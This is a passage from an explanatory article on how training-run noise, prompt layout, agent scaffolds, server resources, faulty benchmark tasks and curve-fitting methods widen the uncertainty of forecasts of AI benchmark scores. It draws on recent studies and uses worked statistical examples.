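Resetting layers is only a stand-in for training from scratch, but Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, found something similar in the PolyPythias runs. They tested whether a model could continue a repeated sequence of numbers. Some of the smaller models never learned to, and others learned abruptly at widely varying points in training. All ten runs at 160 million parameters succeeded, as did all ten at 410 million.

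A standard deviation is a poor summary of the scores near such a threshold. If half the runs score 0% and half score 26%, the mean is 13% with a standard deviation of 13 points, but no run scores near 13%. Assuming a normal distribution is fair for a broad benchmark when every run has already learned the basic skills the benchmark requires, but not for a skill that models of that size are only starting to acquire.

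### Fine-tuning

Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a smaller, more specialised set of data. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, fine-tuned a model with about 35 billion parameters to reason in Greek. After several weeks of comparing data sets and training recipes, they retrained one configuration twice, changing only the random seed. The three runs scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4%. This 7.7-point range was wider than every effect of data or recipe they had measured from single runs.

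The paper reports a sampling error of plus or minus 3.4 points on its 1,000-question test and describes training noise as roughly twice as large. If 3.4 is the half-width of a 95% interval, the sampling standard error is about 1.7 points. The standard deviation across seeds was 4.4 points, about 2.5 times as large. That ratio is very uncertain because it comes from only three runs. The 95% interval for the seed standard deviation is 2.3 to 27.7 points, although even the low end is above the sampling standard error.

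Much of the drop in the low-scoring run may have little to do with reasoning. That model left out the requested answer line on 41% of questions, compared with 10% and 3% for the others, and its score on logic questions fell by about 20 points. A single formatting problem can lose a model marks on hundreds of questions at once, which violates the assumption that errors are independent.

Fine-tuning is usually short, and short training leaves real differences between runs. When Jordan trained the image classifier for 4 passes through the data instead of 64, the standard deviation rose from 0.15 to 0.56 points, nearly all of it real differences in quality. The amount of noise in fine-tuning is still surprising, because starting from a pretrained network ought to reduce it. When Kwok and colleagues disturbed networks' parameters, pretrained networks were orders of magnitude more stable than newly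 initialised ones, although more pretraining made some language models less stable.

How much scores vary between training runs also depends on the model. Jordan fine-tuned two versions of BERT, an older language model, 1,000 times each to recognise paraphrases. Scores had a standard deviation of 0.80 points for the smaller version and 2.24 for the larger. The estimated real differences in quality between runs were 0.21 and 2.08 points, so the variation was mostly luck for the smaller model but mostly real for the larger one. *Projected Distillation* (2026) reports a more extreme case, in which three training runs with different seeds scored 74.9%, 31.1% and 68.8% on MATH-500.

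### Reinforcement learning

Developers now train reasoning models partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and training strengthens the behaviour that led to correct answers. Hochlehnert and colleagues reported swings of several points on AIME when they tested the same finished models repeatedly, so those swings don't measure how much scores change when this training is repeated.

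Studies that repeated the training mostly found modest noise. In *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026), scores from three runs of a standard algorithm had a standard deviation of 0.46 points for a 1.5-billion-parameter model and 0.44 for a 7-billion-parameter model. Each score is an average over six maths benchmarks with 32 answers per problem, which removes much of the noise. If the benchmarks varied independently and equally, the standard deviation for a single benchmark would be about √6 times as large, or 1.1 points. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) reports noise of 0.7 to 1.0 points on hard programming problems at 7 billion parameters and less than 0.5 at 32 billion.

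Agents are harder to judge because their benchmarks are small. *OpenThoughts-Agent* (2026) compares three nearly identical training runs of an 8-billion-parameter model. Their scores differed by 1.5 points on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified and by 2.7 to 5.3 points on benchmarks with 50 to 127 tasks. The researchers tested one of the trained models twice and attributed most of the variation in scores to testing rather than training.

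Noise also affects the curves that forecasters fit. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) fits an S-shaped curve to the share of held-out maths problems a model solves as its training continues. Across three runs, the level at which the curve flattens had an error margin of ±2 points.

*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, warns against believing a 2-point gain from a single seed. This is sound advice for a single small benchmark, but it seems too strict for an average over six benchmarks with a seed standard deviation near 0.45, because the difference between two single runs would have a standard deviation of only about 0.6. Most of these studies used three runs, so their low figures are as uncertain as Kirouane and Petrocheilos's high one.

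### What to assume about frontier models

All of these models are far smaller than the ones most forecasts are about, so training noise at the frontier has to be inferred. Each of Madaan and colleagues' ten runs took about 9 × 10²¹ FLOP, less than 1% of the 10²⁴ FLOP at which Zhang and colleagues placed one of their forecast boundaries. The obvious reason for using small models is cost. *ReScraper* (2026) measures seed noise only for its smallest model, with 400 million parameters, and describes this as common practice.

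One way to estimate training noise on another benchmark is to scale it to the sampling standard error. At Madaan and colleagues' final checkpoints, training noise ranged from about a quarter of that error (HellaSwag) to 1.3 times it (MMLU). For a model that completes 80% of SWE-bench Verified, where the standard error is 1.8 points, the same ratios would give training noise of 0.5 to 2.4 points. They found that noise stayed fairly constant as their models improved, and suggest that their estimates may hold for longer training. This gives the extrapolation some support, but their models could barely do school maths.

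The evidence is mixed on whether larger models vary less between training runs. Larger models learned basic skills more reliably in the experiments by Zhao, Baherwani and their colleagues, and the 32-billion-parameter programming model varied less than the smaller one. But the larger BERT model was the unstable one, and the only failed runs in PolyPythias were at the largest size.

Reinforcement-learning studies generally repeat only the last stage of a frontier model's training from a shared starting point, so they miss whatever noise pretraining and fine-tuning contribute. However, developers can discard or restart a run that collapses, which keeps the worst failures out of published scores and reduces the variation in them. A standard deviation of 1 or 2 points is a reasonable working assumption for an established skill on a benchmark with several hundred questions. For a skill that has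 only just begun to appear, the evidence from small models doesn't support any single figure.

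## How much do the prompt format and the test setup change a score?

The setup is everything about a test apart from the model: the prompt, the scaffold, the time limit, the computer and the version of the benchmark. A change to the setup moves a score in a fixed direction, unlike the noise from questions, answers and training. If a badly laid out prompt lowers a model's score by 5 points, it lowers it by about 5 points on every run, and averaging a hundred runs won't correct the error.

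A setup difference doesn't always harm a forecast. Any measured score can be written as

measured score = score in a reference setup + offset of the actual setup + noise

A curve fitted to such scores includes their offset, so the miss contains

offset of the target's setup − offset of the fitted models' setup

If the setup stays the same, this difference is zero. A forecast of 60 can be correct even though a better prompt would have raised the score to 65. But if the tester switches to the better prompt for the target model, the forecast misses by 5 points, even with a perfect curve and no noise. Developers can avoid this by testing their small and large models in the same way. Observers who collect published scores often can't, because each company chooses its own setup.

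The offset only cancels completely if it is the same for every model, and often it isn't.

### Measuring the effect of layout

Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, built a tool called FormatSpread to measure how much a score depends on layout alone. It treats a prompt as a series of fields. Each field has a descriptor such as "Passage", a separator such as a colon, and a slot for the text. Two formats are equivalent if they have the same fields and descriptors and differ only in separators, spacing, capital letters or the style of numbering. For example, one format might put both fields on one line:

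Passage: (text) || Answer: (text)

An equivalent format has capitals and a line break:

PASSAGE: (text)
ANSWER: (text)

FormatSpread draws a random sample of equivalent formats and looks for the best and the worst. Testing every format on every question would take too much computation, so it uses a multi-armed bandit method to choose which formats to test. For each format, it keeps a distribution of plausible accuracies based on the right and wrong answers so far. To find the best format, it repeatedly draws one value from every distribution, tests the format with the highest value on a small new batch of questions, and updates that format's distribution. Promising formats therefore get most of the questions. It uses half of its evaluations to find the best format and half to find the worst. The spread is the difference between their accuracies.

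Sclar and colleagues applied this to 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks. With 10 formats per task, the median spread was 7.5 points across their models. A fifth of the tasks had a spread of at least 15 points in every test of the Llama-2 models. The largest spread was 76 points, for the 13-billion-parameter version. The median was 17 points for the 70-billion-parameter Llama-2, and 6.4 points for GPT-3.5 in a search over 320 formats.

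A spread is the gap between the best and worst formats, so it overstates the risk of picking one format at random. It also grows with the number of formats tested. If accuracies roughly follow a bell curve, the best and worst of 10 formats are about 3.1 standard deviations apart, and the best and worst of 320 are about 5.8 apart. The median spread of 7.5 points across 10 formats then corresponds to a standard deviation of 2.4 points, and GPT-3.5's spread of 6.4 points across 320 formats corresponds to 1.1 points.

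The best format also differed from model to model, which matters more for forecasting. When one of the two larger Llama-2 models beat the other by at least 2 points in one format, a different format put the other model ahead by at least 2 points in 14% of cases. In three quarters of these reversals, both results were statistically significant. Using one format throughout therefore still shifts models' scores by different amounts, and these differences look like scatter around the forecaster's curve.

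### Are newer models less sensitive?

These models are now several years old. *DOVE* (Habba, Arviv and colleagues, 2025) describes a larger and more recent collection of more than 250 million prompt variants and model outputs. It reports that models were less sensitive to prompt variation when the prompt included a few solved examples, and that some questions were hard in every variant.

*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models, including two commercial ones, on six multiple-choice benchmarks, and varied the prompts without changing the right answer. For each kind of change, the table gives the drop in points from the original prompt to the worst variant, averaged over the six benchmarks. Padding means extra spaces, quotation marks or line breaks around the prompt.

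| Model | Typos, split words and similar | Padding | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5 | 9.3 | 0.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3 32B | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.5 | 6.7 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 0.0 |

Romanou and colleagues conclude that frontier models are sensitive in much the same way as smaller open ones, which is true for typos but not for padding. With padding, the commercial models lost 1 or 2 points, while the open ones lost between 5 and 22. The padding results are the better guide to how much published scores vary with layout, because padding is the change most like the ones in FormatSpread and few testers would put typos in their questions on purpose.

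They also attribute about half of the variance in most open models' marks, and more than a quarter in the commercial models', to the prompt. These shares are upper limits because each model answered each variant only once, so answer-sampling noise counts as an effect of the prompt. GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, which may have made it look more sensitive to the prompt than it is in normal use. Reasoning made little difference for Claude Opus 4.5, though: its average loss from the most harmful word-level changes fell only from 2.8 to 2.4 points when it worked through the questions step by step.

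The research organisation Epoch AI found no clear effect of the prompt when it ran the open model gpt-oss on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions, with several prompts and temperatures (*Why benchmarking is hard*). The average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, not a statistically significant difference. One run at 77% has a standard error of 3 points, so a few runs with the same prompt could easily differ by 6 points.

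A model may have seen a benchmark's published wording in training, so rewording the questions can lower its score. *Forget What You Know about LLMs Evaluations* reports that 26 models lost 2.15% on average when the researchers rephrased the questions in MMLU, the broad knowledge test. Models with higher scores tended to lose more. A loss that grows with the score changes the slope of a trend, so a forecaster can't correct for it by adding the same number to every score.

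These studies tested different changes on different tasks, so they can't show exactly how much sensitivity has fallen. Still, for a current frontier model on a multiple-choice benchmark, allowing 1 or 2 points for an unknown layout seems reasonable, while allowing 17 would be far too much.

### Letters or answer text on MMLU

Changing how the model has to answer can affect the score much more than changing the prompt's layout. In the standard version of MMLU, the prompt lists four options labeled A to D, and the tester takes the letter to which the model assigns the highest probability. In the cloze version, the prompt doesn't list the options, and the tester compares the probabilities of the answer texts, much as Bhagia and colleagues did for HellaSwag.

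Madaan and colleagues compared the two versions on the same questions. Llama 3 70B scored 78.7% with letters and 60.6% with answer text, a drop of 18.1 points. Their own ten 7-billion-parameter models averaged 25.9% with letters, about the level of chance, and 37.5% with answer text, a gain of 11.6 points. Because the difference changes direction between models, no single offset could convert one kind of score into the other.

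The small models could clearly answer some of the questions, but their scores with letters didn't reflect this, and those scores didn't rise steadily during training either. Madaan and colleagues measured how steadily the scores rose across 21 checkpoints, on a scale where 1 means that every later checkpoint beat every earlier one and 0 means no trend. The result was 0.95 for answer text and 0.09 for letters. If there were no ties, the later of two checkpoints had the higher score in about 97% of pairs with answer text, but in only 55% with letters.

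They then trained a 13-billion-parameter model for longer. Its letter score jumped after about 800 billion tokens and stayed above its answer-text score. A forecaster who had only the earlier letter scores would have seen a flat line at 25% and had no reason to predict a rise. Extending that line to Llama 3 70B would give a forecast more than 50 points too low. More questions or seeds would only have measured the flat line more precisely.

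Scoring the answer text makes the trend visible, but a forecast from that trend predicts the answer-text score, while developers usually publish the letter score. The forecaster therefore has to convert one to the other. Across 70 models, Madaan and colleagues found a correlation of 0.92 between the two scores. Even with a correlation this high, a straight-line conversion would leave errors with a standard deviation equal to √(1 − 0.92²), or 39%, of the standard deviation of the letter scores. If the letter scores had a standard deviation of 15 points, the conversion alone would typically be off by about 6 points.

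### Repeated runs and scaffolds

Random noise and setup differences both tend to be large for agents. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) measured the two together. It combined three open models with two scaffolds and two temperature settings, and ran each of the 12 combinations ten times on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, for a total of 60,000 single-task runs.

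For each combination, the best and worst of the ten scores were 2.2 to 6.0 points apart. The standard deviations ranged from 0.7 to 1.8 points and were no smaller at temperature zero. Two attempts at the same task often diverged within the first few percent of their text, and the agent could then reach a quite different solution. A published improvement of 2 or 3 points based on single runs may therefore well be due to chance.

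One of the models, DeepSWE, averaged 34.4% with the scaffold used in its training. The standard error of a single run, based only on the number of tasks, is 2.1 points. The model's scores had a standard deviation of 1.5 points across runs, so about half of the variance came from differences in its answers and half from the choice of tasks. In five attempts, it solved 15.5% of the tasks every time, 47.1% never, and the other 37.4% only some of the time.

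The differences between setups in the same experiment were much larger. Devstral 2 averaged 63.5% with a minimal scaffold that the researchers wrote and 34.9% with R2E-Gym, a more elaborate one. DeepSWE, which was trained with R2E-Gym, scored 3 points higher with it than with the minimal scaffold. Reducing the temperature to zero lowered DeepSWE's score with the minimal scaffold by 11 points.

Stronger models' scores also depend on the scaffold. Epoch AI found that switching scaffolds on SWE-bench Verified changed the score by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking.

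### Time, memory and servers

An agent's score can depend on the computer it uses, even when the model, scaffold and tasks are the same. The agent has to install software, run programs and wait for results, and a computer with too little memory may stop it before it finishes a task.

Anthropic's *Quantifying Infrastructure Noise in Agentic Coding Evals* (February 2026) reports how computing resources affect benchmark scores. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks for agents, scores differed by 6 points between the setups with the least and the most resources, a gap too large to attribute to chance. On SWE-bench, the gap was only 1.54 points.

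ZenML's *Infrastructure Noise in Agentic Coding Evaluations* (2026), a summary of the study, reports results from six setups. Extra resources, up to about three times the specified amount, mainly prevented failures unrelated to the model's ability, which makes the test more accurate. Beyond that, they let agents solve tasks they couldn't solve before, which makes the test easier.

Time limits can matter even more. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared two scaffolds on the revised version of Terminal-Bench. GPT-5.4 scored about 20 points higher with OpenAI's own scaffold, Codex, than with Terminus 2, the benchmark's standard one. Raising the time limit to as much as 32 times the original removed most of the gap. For the smaller GPT-5.4 mini, the gap shrank from 30 points to 5. Terminus 2 had scored lower mostly because it was slower. Under the normal limit,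 more than half of all failed attempts ran out of time, so a faster server could probably raise a score with no change to the model.

Many companies offer the same open model on their own servers, and its score can depend on which company runs it. Epoch AI found that some servers cut answers short or returned errors, and that this happened more often with newly released models. This is a particular problem for forecasters, who are most likely to check their forecasts against a new model's first published scores.

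Testers also differ in how they treat failed requests. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* describes a test of Grok 4 in which 8 of 48 research-level maths problems (17%) had connection errors. Epoch AI sent these straight to grading, which usually meant a mark of 0. The published score was 2%.

Several such differences can add up. OpenAI reported a score of 32% for its model o3-mini on FrontierMath, the benchmark that includes these problems, while Epoch AI reported 11%, according to a comment on *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*. Epoch AI suggests that OpenAI may have used a stronger scaffold, let its models compute for longer, or tested them on a different selection of problems. A forecaster who fitted a curve to one organisation's scores and checked it against the other's could be off by 21 points even if they had the trend right.

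### Faulty tasks

Some tasks are impossible to pass fairly because the answer key is wrong or the grading program checks for something that isn't in the instructions. Audits of several leading benchmarks in 2026 found many such tasks.

Buchanan and colleagues found faults in 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0, although reviewers had checked the tasks carefully before release. In one, the instructions asked for PostgreSQL, a type of database, but the tests checked for the query language of a different system, according to the release notes of Terminal-Bench (2026). Other tasks allowed too little memory or time. In 12 of the 28, something outside the benchmark, such as a software package or a web page, had changed since its release. These outside changes are a particular problem for forecasters because a model's score can fall from one month to the next while the benchmark's version number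 stays the same.

The repaired benchmark is Terminal-Bench 2.1. When Buchanan and colleagues tested 19 agents on both versions, scores rose by up to 12 points but the ranking barely changed. The rank correlation was 0.958, where 1 would mean an identical order, and no agent moved by more than three places. Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* lists scores for 14 combinations of model and scaffold, including these six:

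| Model | Scaffold | Version 2.0 | Version 2.1 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Code | 58.0 | 70.1 | +12.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Terminus 2 | 62.9 | 63.8 | +0.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | Codex | 76.0 | 77.3 | +1.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | Terminus 2 | 55.1 | 54.8 | −0.3 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | Codex | 57.8 | 66.1 | +8.3 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | Terminus 2 | 37.8 | 36.9 | −0.9 |

Across all 14, the average gain was 7.1 points with the developers' own scaffolds and 2.5 with Terminus 2. For Claude Opus 4.6, the repairs reversed which scaffold scored higher. A stable ranking helps someone choose the best agent, but forecasting a score also requires the scores themselves to be accurate.

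Errors were even more common in FrontierMath. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports that a June 2026 update addressed errors in 42% of the problems. Epoch AI corrected 135 problems and removed 12. Scores rose across the board, but the ranking again stayed similar, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026).

Epoch AI adjusts old FrontierMath scores for faulty problems before using the scores in its index of general ability. The error rate in the three easier tiers was 43%, so Epoch treats 57% as the highest possible score and divides each score by 0.57. Gemini 3 Pro's 38% on the old version becomes 67%, and its standard error grows from 3 points to about 5. The adjustment assumes that no model gets credit for a faulty problem.

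OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that o3 didn't solve consistently. At least 59.4% of them, about 82 tasks or 16% of the benchmark, had serious faults, so the highest fair score would be about 84%. But GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and its reasoning on one of them included a detail from the software's later release notes. Every frontier model tested could reproduce parts of some published tasks or solutions. A model can therefore score above 84% without being better at programming.

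OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, then audited it too. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the 731 public tasks are broken and withdraws the recommendation. The best score had already reached 80.3%. Dividing that score by 0.7 to correct for the broken tasks, as for FrontierMath, would give an impossible 115%. Models can still pass some broken tasks, because some have tests too weak to catch an incomplete solution and others leave out a requirement that a model may guess or remember. An error rate alone therefore doesn't give the highest possible score, and a forecaster can't simply use it to set the level where an S-shaped curve flattens.

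### What a revision does to an existing forecast

Suppose someone had used Terminal-Bench 2.0 scores to forecast that Gemini 3.1 Pro with Terminus 2 would score 65%. It scored 63.0% on version 2.0, so the forecast was 2 points too high. It scored 70.7% on version 2.1, which makes the same forecast 5.7 points too low. The revision could also hide an error: a forecast of 71% would have been 8 points too high on version 2.0 but only 0.3 points too high on version 2.1.

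The simplest remedy is to test the new model on the old version of the benchmark, if that version still works. This checks the forecast fairly, though the score partly measures how well the model copes with faulty tasks.

Another option is to convert the forecast to the new version. For the 14 combinations listed by Snorkel AI, the average gain was 4.8 points, with a standard deviation of 3.9. Adding 4.8 points to an old forecast would typically still leave an error of about 4 points, although some of this is ordinary noise in the two scores. Using a fitted line can also leave a large error for some agents. The line Buchanan and colleagues fitted to their 19 agents is more than 7 points too low for Claude Opus 4.6 with Claude Code.

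It is better to correct the old scores and fit the curve again. How much work this takes depends on what changed, which Terminal-Bench now shows in its version numbers. If the first number changes, the tasks, prompts or computing resources are different, and testers have to run the models again. If the second changes, only the grading is different, so they can regrade the stored answers. If only the third changes, old scores remain valid.

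Epoch AI made both kinds of correction in January 2026, after it found faults in two of the hardest FrontierMath problems. The grading program for one problem was wrong, so Epoch AI regraded the old answers. The statement of the other problem was wrong, so it reran only the models that had scored above 10%. GPT-5.2 Pro got both problems right, which was worth about 4 points. Leaving out the weaker models saved money, but they had no chance to gain from the second correction. If one of them could have solved the corrected problem, the trend from weak to strong models would now look slightly too steep.

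Researchers can rerun old models only while the developers still offer them. Without reruns, scores from different versions of a benchmark may not be comparable. Snorkel AI's pages list a top score of 42.7% on Terminal-Bench 3.0, by Claude Opus 5, and 64.8% on version 4.0, by Claude Opus 5.5. Between the two versions, the benchmark's maintainers removed 8 tasks, repaired 19 and set the time limit for every task to eight hours. Claude Opus 5.5 may well be much better, but anyone who draws a line through the two scores will also count the easier conditions as progress.

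## How wide an interval does the noise force on a forecast?

Even if a forecaster tests every model in the same setup, a forecast can miss because the curve has the wrong shape, because luck in the fitted models' scores tilted it, or because the target model's own score came out high or low. The three errors add up:

forecast − score = curve misfit + carried noise − target noise

Target noise is the target's score minus the average score its recipe would get over many retrainings and retests. Carried noise is the actual forecast minus the forecast the same kind of curve would give if the fitted models' scores had no noise. Curve misfit is the noise-free forecast's error in predicting the recipe's average score.

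The earlier forecast was 42 for a model that scored 40, a miss of 2 points. Suppose the recipe's average score is 41, and a fit to noise-free scores would have given 44. The curve misfit is then 44 − 41 = 3 points, the carried noise is 42 − 44 = −2, and the target noise is 40 − 41 = −1. The miss equals the misfit plus the carried noise minus the target noise, or 3 − 2 + 1 = 2. It is smaller than the misfit because the carried noise offset 2 points and the target noise added only 1 back.

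Nobody can split a single miss this way in practice, because the averages are unknown. Over many forecasts, though, the squares add up, provided that luck in the target is independent of luck in the fitted models:

average squared error = misfit² + variance of carried noise + variance of target noise

The last term alone gives the noise floor. Forecasters have to estimate the curve from noisy scores, so even a curve of the right form will miss by more than the floor. A fair test of a forecasting method also has to allow for the noise carried over from those scores.

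### Which kinds of noise count

If the forecast is about a score on a published set of questions, the interval has to cover answer-sampling noise and training noise, but not question-sampling noise. An unusually easy set raises the fitted models' scores as well as the target model's, so the fitted curve already includes most of the increase.

If the forecast is about ability, such as the share of all similar software bugs that a model could fix, the interval must also include question-sampling noise. Fitting the forecast to more models' scores doesn't reduce this noise, because all the models answered the same questions.

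DeepSWE's noise on SWE-bench Verified was 1.5 points between repeated runs, or 2.1 points including the choice of tasks. If training noise is 1 point, the target noise is √(1.5² + 1²) = 1.8 points for a score on the published tasks and √(2.1² + 1²) = 2.3 points for ability. The 2.3 figure is probably a little high, because part of training noise is luck with particular tasks, which the 2.1 points already include.

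### Extrapolating a straight line

Carried noise grows with the distance to the target. For a straight line, an exact formula describes how fast. Suppose that n models have scores yᵢ at positions xᵢ, where x counts powers of ten of compute, and that each score has independent noise with standard deviation s. The least-squares line passes through the average point (x̄, ȳ) with slope

b = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)yᵢ / Sxx, where Sxx = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)²

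The average score ȳ has variance s²/n. The slope is a weighted sum of the scores, so its variance is s²Σ(xᵢ − x̄)²/Sxx², which simplifies to s²/Sxx. The forecast at a target position x* is ȳ + b(x* − x̄), so the distance from the average position multiplies any error in the slope. Errors in ȳ and b are uncorrelated, so their variances add. With s² for the target's own noise, the total is

prediction variance = s²(1 + 1/n + (x* − x̄)²/Sxx)

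For example, a line fitted to three models at 0, 1 and 2 powers of ten of compute might be used to forecast the score at 4, a hundred times the compute of the largest fitted model. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 0.8 points, about the training noise that Madaan and colleagues measured on ARC-Challenge. Then x̄ = 1 and Sxx = 2, so the bracket is 1 + 1/3 + 9/2 = 5.83. The forecast error has a standard deviation of 0.8 × √5.83, or about 1.9 points, and the 95% prediction interval extends 3.8 points either side of the forecast. The target's own noise accounts for 17% of the variance, and uncertainty in the slope accounts for nearly all the rest.

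This calculation assumes that the forecaster knows the noise. Someone who has only the three scores must estimate it from their scatter around the line, and fitting the line's height and slope leaves only one degree of freedom for that. The three points may lie almost exactly on a line by chance, so the estimate would come out below 0.1 points about one time in ten. To allow for this, the multiplier rises from 1.96 to 12.7, its value in Student's t distribution with one degree of freedom. If the estimate is 0.8 points, the interval is about 25 points either way, too wide to be useful for most purposes.

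The table shows how other sets of fitted models would change the interval for the same target.

| Positions of the fitted models | Standard deviation | 95% interval, noise known | 95% interval, noise estimated as 0.8 from the fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2 | 1.9 | ±3.8 | ±25 |
| 0, 1, 2, two models at each | 1.5 | ±2.9 | ±4.1 |
| 0, 1, 2, 3 | 1.3 | ±2.5 | ±5.4 |
| 0, 1, 2, ten models at each | 1.0 | ±1.9 | ±2.0 |

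Training each small model twice helps mainly by showing how large the noise is. Adding one model at position 3 narrows the known-noise interval more because it shortens the extrapolation, but that model takes about nine times as much compute to train as the first three together. However many models are fitted, the interval can't be narrower than 1.6 points either way, because the target's own score is noisy.

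A claim about ability is also subject to question-sampling noise. If that noise has a standard deviation of 1.5 points, roughly the value for DeepSWE, the total standard deviation for the first row rises from 1.9 to 2.4 points and the interval widens from ±3.8 to ±4.8 points.

The same formula applies to loss if the forecaster knows the floor E, because the excess loss above E follows a power law, which is a straight line on logarithmic scales. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (Zhao and Ren, 2026) illustrates this with synthetic runs, and its uncertainty band widens steadily with distance. An error of 0.01 in the exponent changes the predicted excess loss by 2.3% at ten times the compute and by 5.9% at 300 times. Having to estimate the floor adds uncertainty. The band also assumes that the power law continues to hold, which Zhao and Ren suggest checking with held-out runs and repeated seeds.

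### From an error in loss to an error in score

A two-step forecast also has to pass through the S-shaped curve that turns loss into accuracy. If u is how far the score has risen from its lower level b towards its upper level a + b, as a fraction, the steepness of the curve is

points of score per unit of loss = a|k|u(1 − u)

The product u(1 − u) peaks at 1/4 halfway up the curve and falls to zero at both ends. The table uses the earlier illustrative curve for a four-choice test (a = 75, b = 25, k = −10). It assumes a standard deviation of 0.02 in the loss forecast and noise of 0.8 points in the target's score.

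| Forecast score | Effect of a 0.02 error in loss | 95% interval for the score |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.9 points | ±2.4 |
| 62.5% | 3.8 points | ±7.5 |
| 90% | 1.7 points | ±3.7 |
| 97% | 0.6 points | ±1.9 |

The same loss forecast therefore gives an interval four times as wide in the middle of the scale as near the top. An accurate forecast of 97% is weak evidence that the loss forecast was good, because a much worse one would have given almost the same score. Relative errors, which *Signal and Noise* (2025) uses for the same kind of curve, exaggerate this difference. In relative terms, the loss error changes the score by 6% at the midpoint and by 0.6% at a score of 97%.

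The ± figures are approximate because the curve bends. At a forecast of 90%, an error of two standard deviations in loss moves the score down to 86% or up to 93%. Passing both ends of the loss interval through the curve is more accurate than multiplying by its slope. An error in the curve's midpoint L₀ matters as much as an equal error in the loss L, since accuracy depends on the difference between them. If the small models score barely above chance, the forecaster may not know L₀ to within 0.02.

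### Why bootstrapping the fit is not enough

Many researchers use the bootstrap to estimate uncertainty for a complicated curve. They draw a new sample from the language models used to fit it, so that some appear twice and others not at all. Then they refit the curve, and repeat the process a few hundred times. The spread of the resulting forecasts seems like a natural prediction interval.

*Practical Scaling Laws* (Bryant and Liu, 2026) explains that the bootstrap interval is too narrow because it measures only how much the fitted curve varies, while a new result also varies around the curve. This is equivalent to leaving out the 1 in the bracket of the straight-line formula. With ten models at each of the three positions, the interval would be 1.1 points either way instead of 1.9, and a supposed 95% interval would contain only about 74% of new scores. With a hundred models at each position,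 it would contain about 33%. Adding data makes the interval more misleading because it reduces the uncertainty in the curve but not the noise in the new score.

The bootstrap also misses most of the error from fitting the wrong kind of curve, because refits that all use the same wrong kind can produce forecasts that agree closely with each other and are all wrong.

The scatter of the fitted models around the curve is no safer a guide to the interval's width. Bryant and Liu fitted several formulas to Farseer, a public collection of about 400 language models trained with one recipe, and held out the tenth trained with the most compute. The formula of Hoffmann and colleagues had a typical error in loss of 0.9% on the models used to fit it and 2.2% on the held-out models. For Bryant and Liu's own formula, the error rose from 0.3% to 0.5%.

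### Intervals from errors on larger runs

Bryant and Liu recommend conformal prediction, which builds an interval from the errors that the method has actually made on held-out data. To make the errors resemble those of an extrapolation, they always predict larger runs from smaller ones:

1. Sort the runs by compute and fit the curve to the cheapest 40%.
2. Predict the loss of every run above that cut. Record each error as the logarithm of the predicted loss minus the logarithm of the actual loss.
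3. Move the cut up by 5% of the runs and repeat, until it passes 85%.
4. Pool the errors and find the two values that leave 5% of them on each side.

These two values give a 90% interval around a new forecast. For example, if they are −0.01 and +0.03, past forecasts have tended to be too high. The interval around a new forecast loss of 2.50 then runs from 2.50 × e^(−0.03) = 2.43 to 2.50 × e^(0.01) = 2.53. It extends further down than up, which corrects for the past bias. If 2.50 is the midpoint of the S-shaped curve above, the interval corresponds to scores of about 58% to 76%, before adding the noise in the score itself.

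The held-out errors include curve misfit, carried noise and target noise, so the forecaster doesn't need to measure each one. Bryant and Liu applied the method to small models trained on simple children's stories. Every formula fitted these models badly, and the intervals were wider than on Hoffmann and colleagues' runs.

The method needs at least 19 errors for a 90% interval, which leaves 5% on each side, and at least 39 for a 95% interval. The errors should also be independent, but here the largest runs enter the pool up to ten times each, once for every position of the cut. The pool therefore holds less information than the same number of independent errors would.

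Conformal prediction assumes exchangeability, under which the new error is equally likely to fall at any rank among the old errors. Bryant and Liu calibrate on larger runs to bring the errors closer to this condition, but extrapolation can still violate it.

The most obvious problem is that an interval calibrated on nearer targets is too narrow for more distant ones. Suppose a forecaster fits a line to models at positions 0, 1 and 2, calibrates the interval on errors at 3, and then uses it for a target at 4. The right interval is 2.9 points either way at 3 but 3.8 at 4, so the supposed 95% interval would contain the score only 86% of the time, even if the linear form were exactly right. If the curve bends beyond the fitted range, coverage could be far lower. In Bryant and Liu's test on the seven largest Farseer models, their formula's forecasts were close to the results and the intervals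 were tight. That is encouraging for short extrapolations, but the targets used only 1.7 to 5.4 times the compute of the largest fitted run, and Bhagia and colleagues extrapolated much further.

A change of recipe or benchmark version also breaks exchangeability. Calibrating on averages of repeated runs and then predicting a single run breaks it too, and makes the interval too narrow. In one collection that Bryant and Liu used, most combinations of model size and data had a single run, but 18 had between 2 and 17. Repeated runs typically differed by 0.027 in loss, but in three cases they differed by 0.17 to 0.36, as much as the forecasting error of any formula on that collection.

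### Intervals for models from many developers

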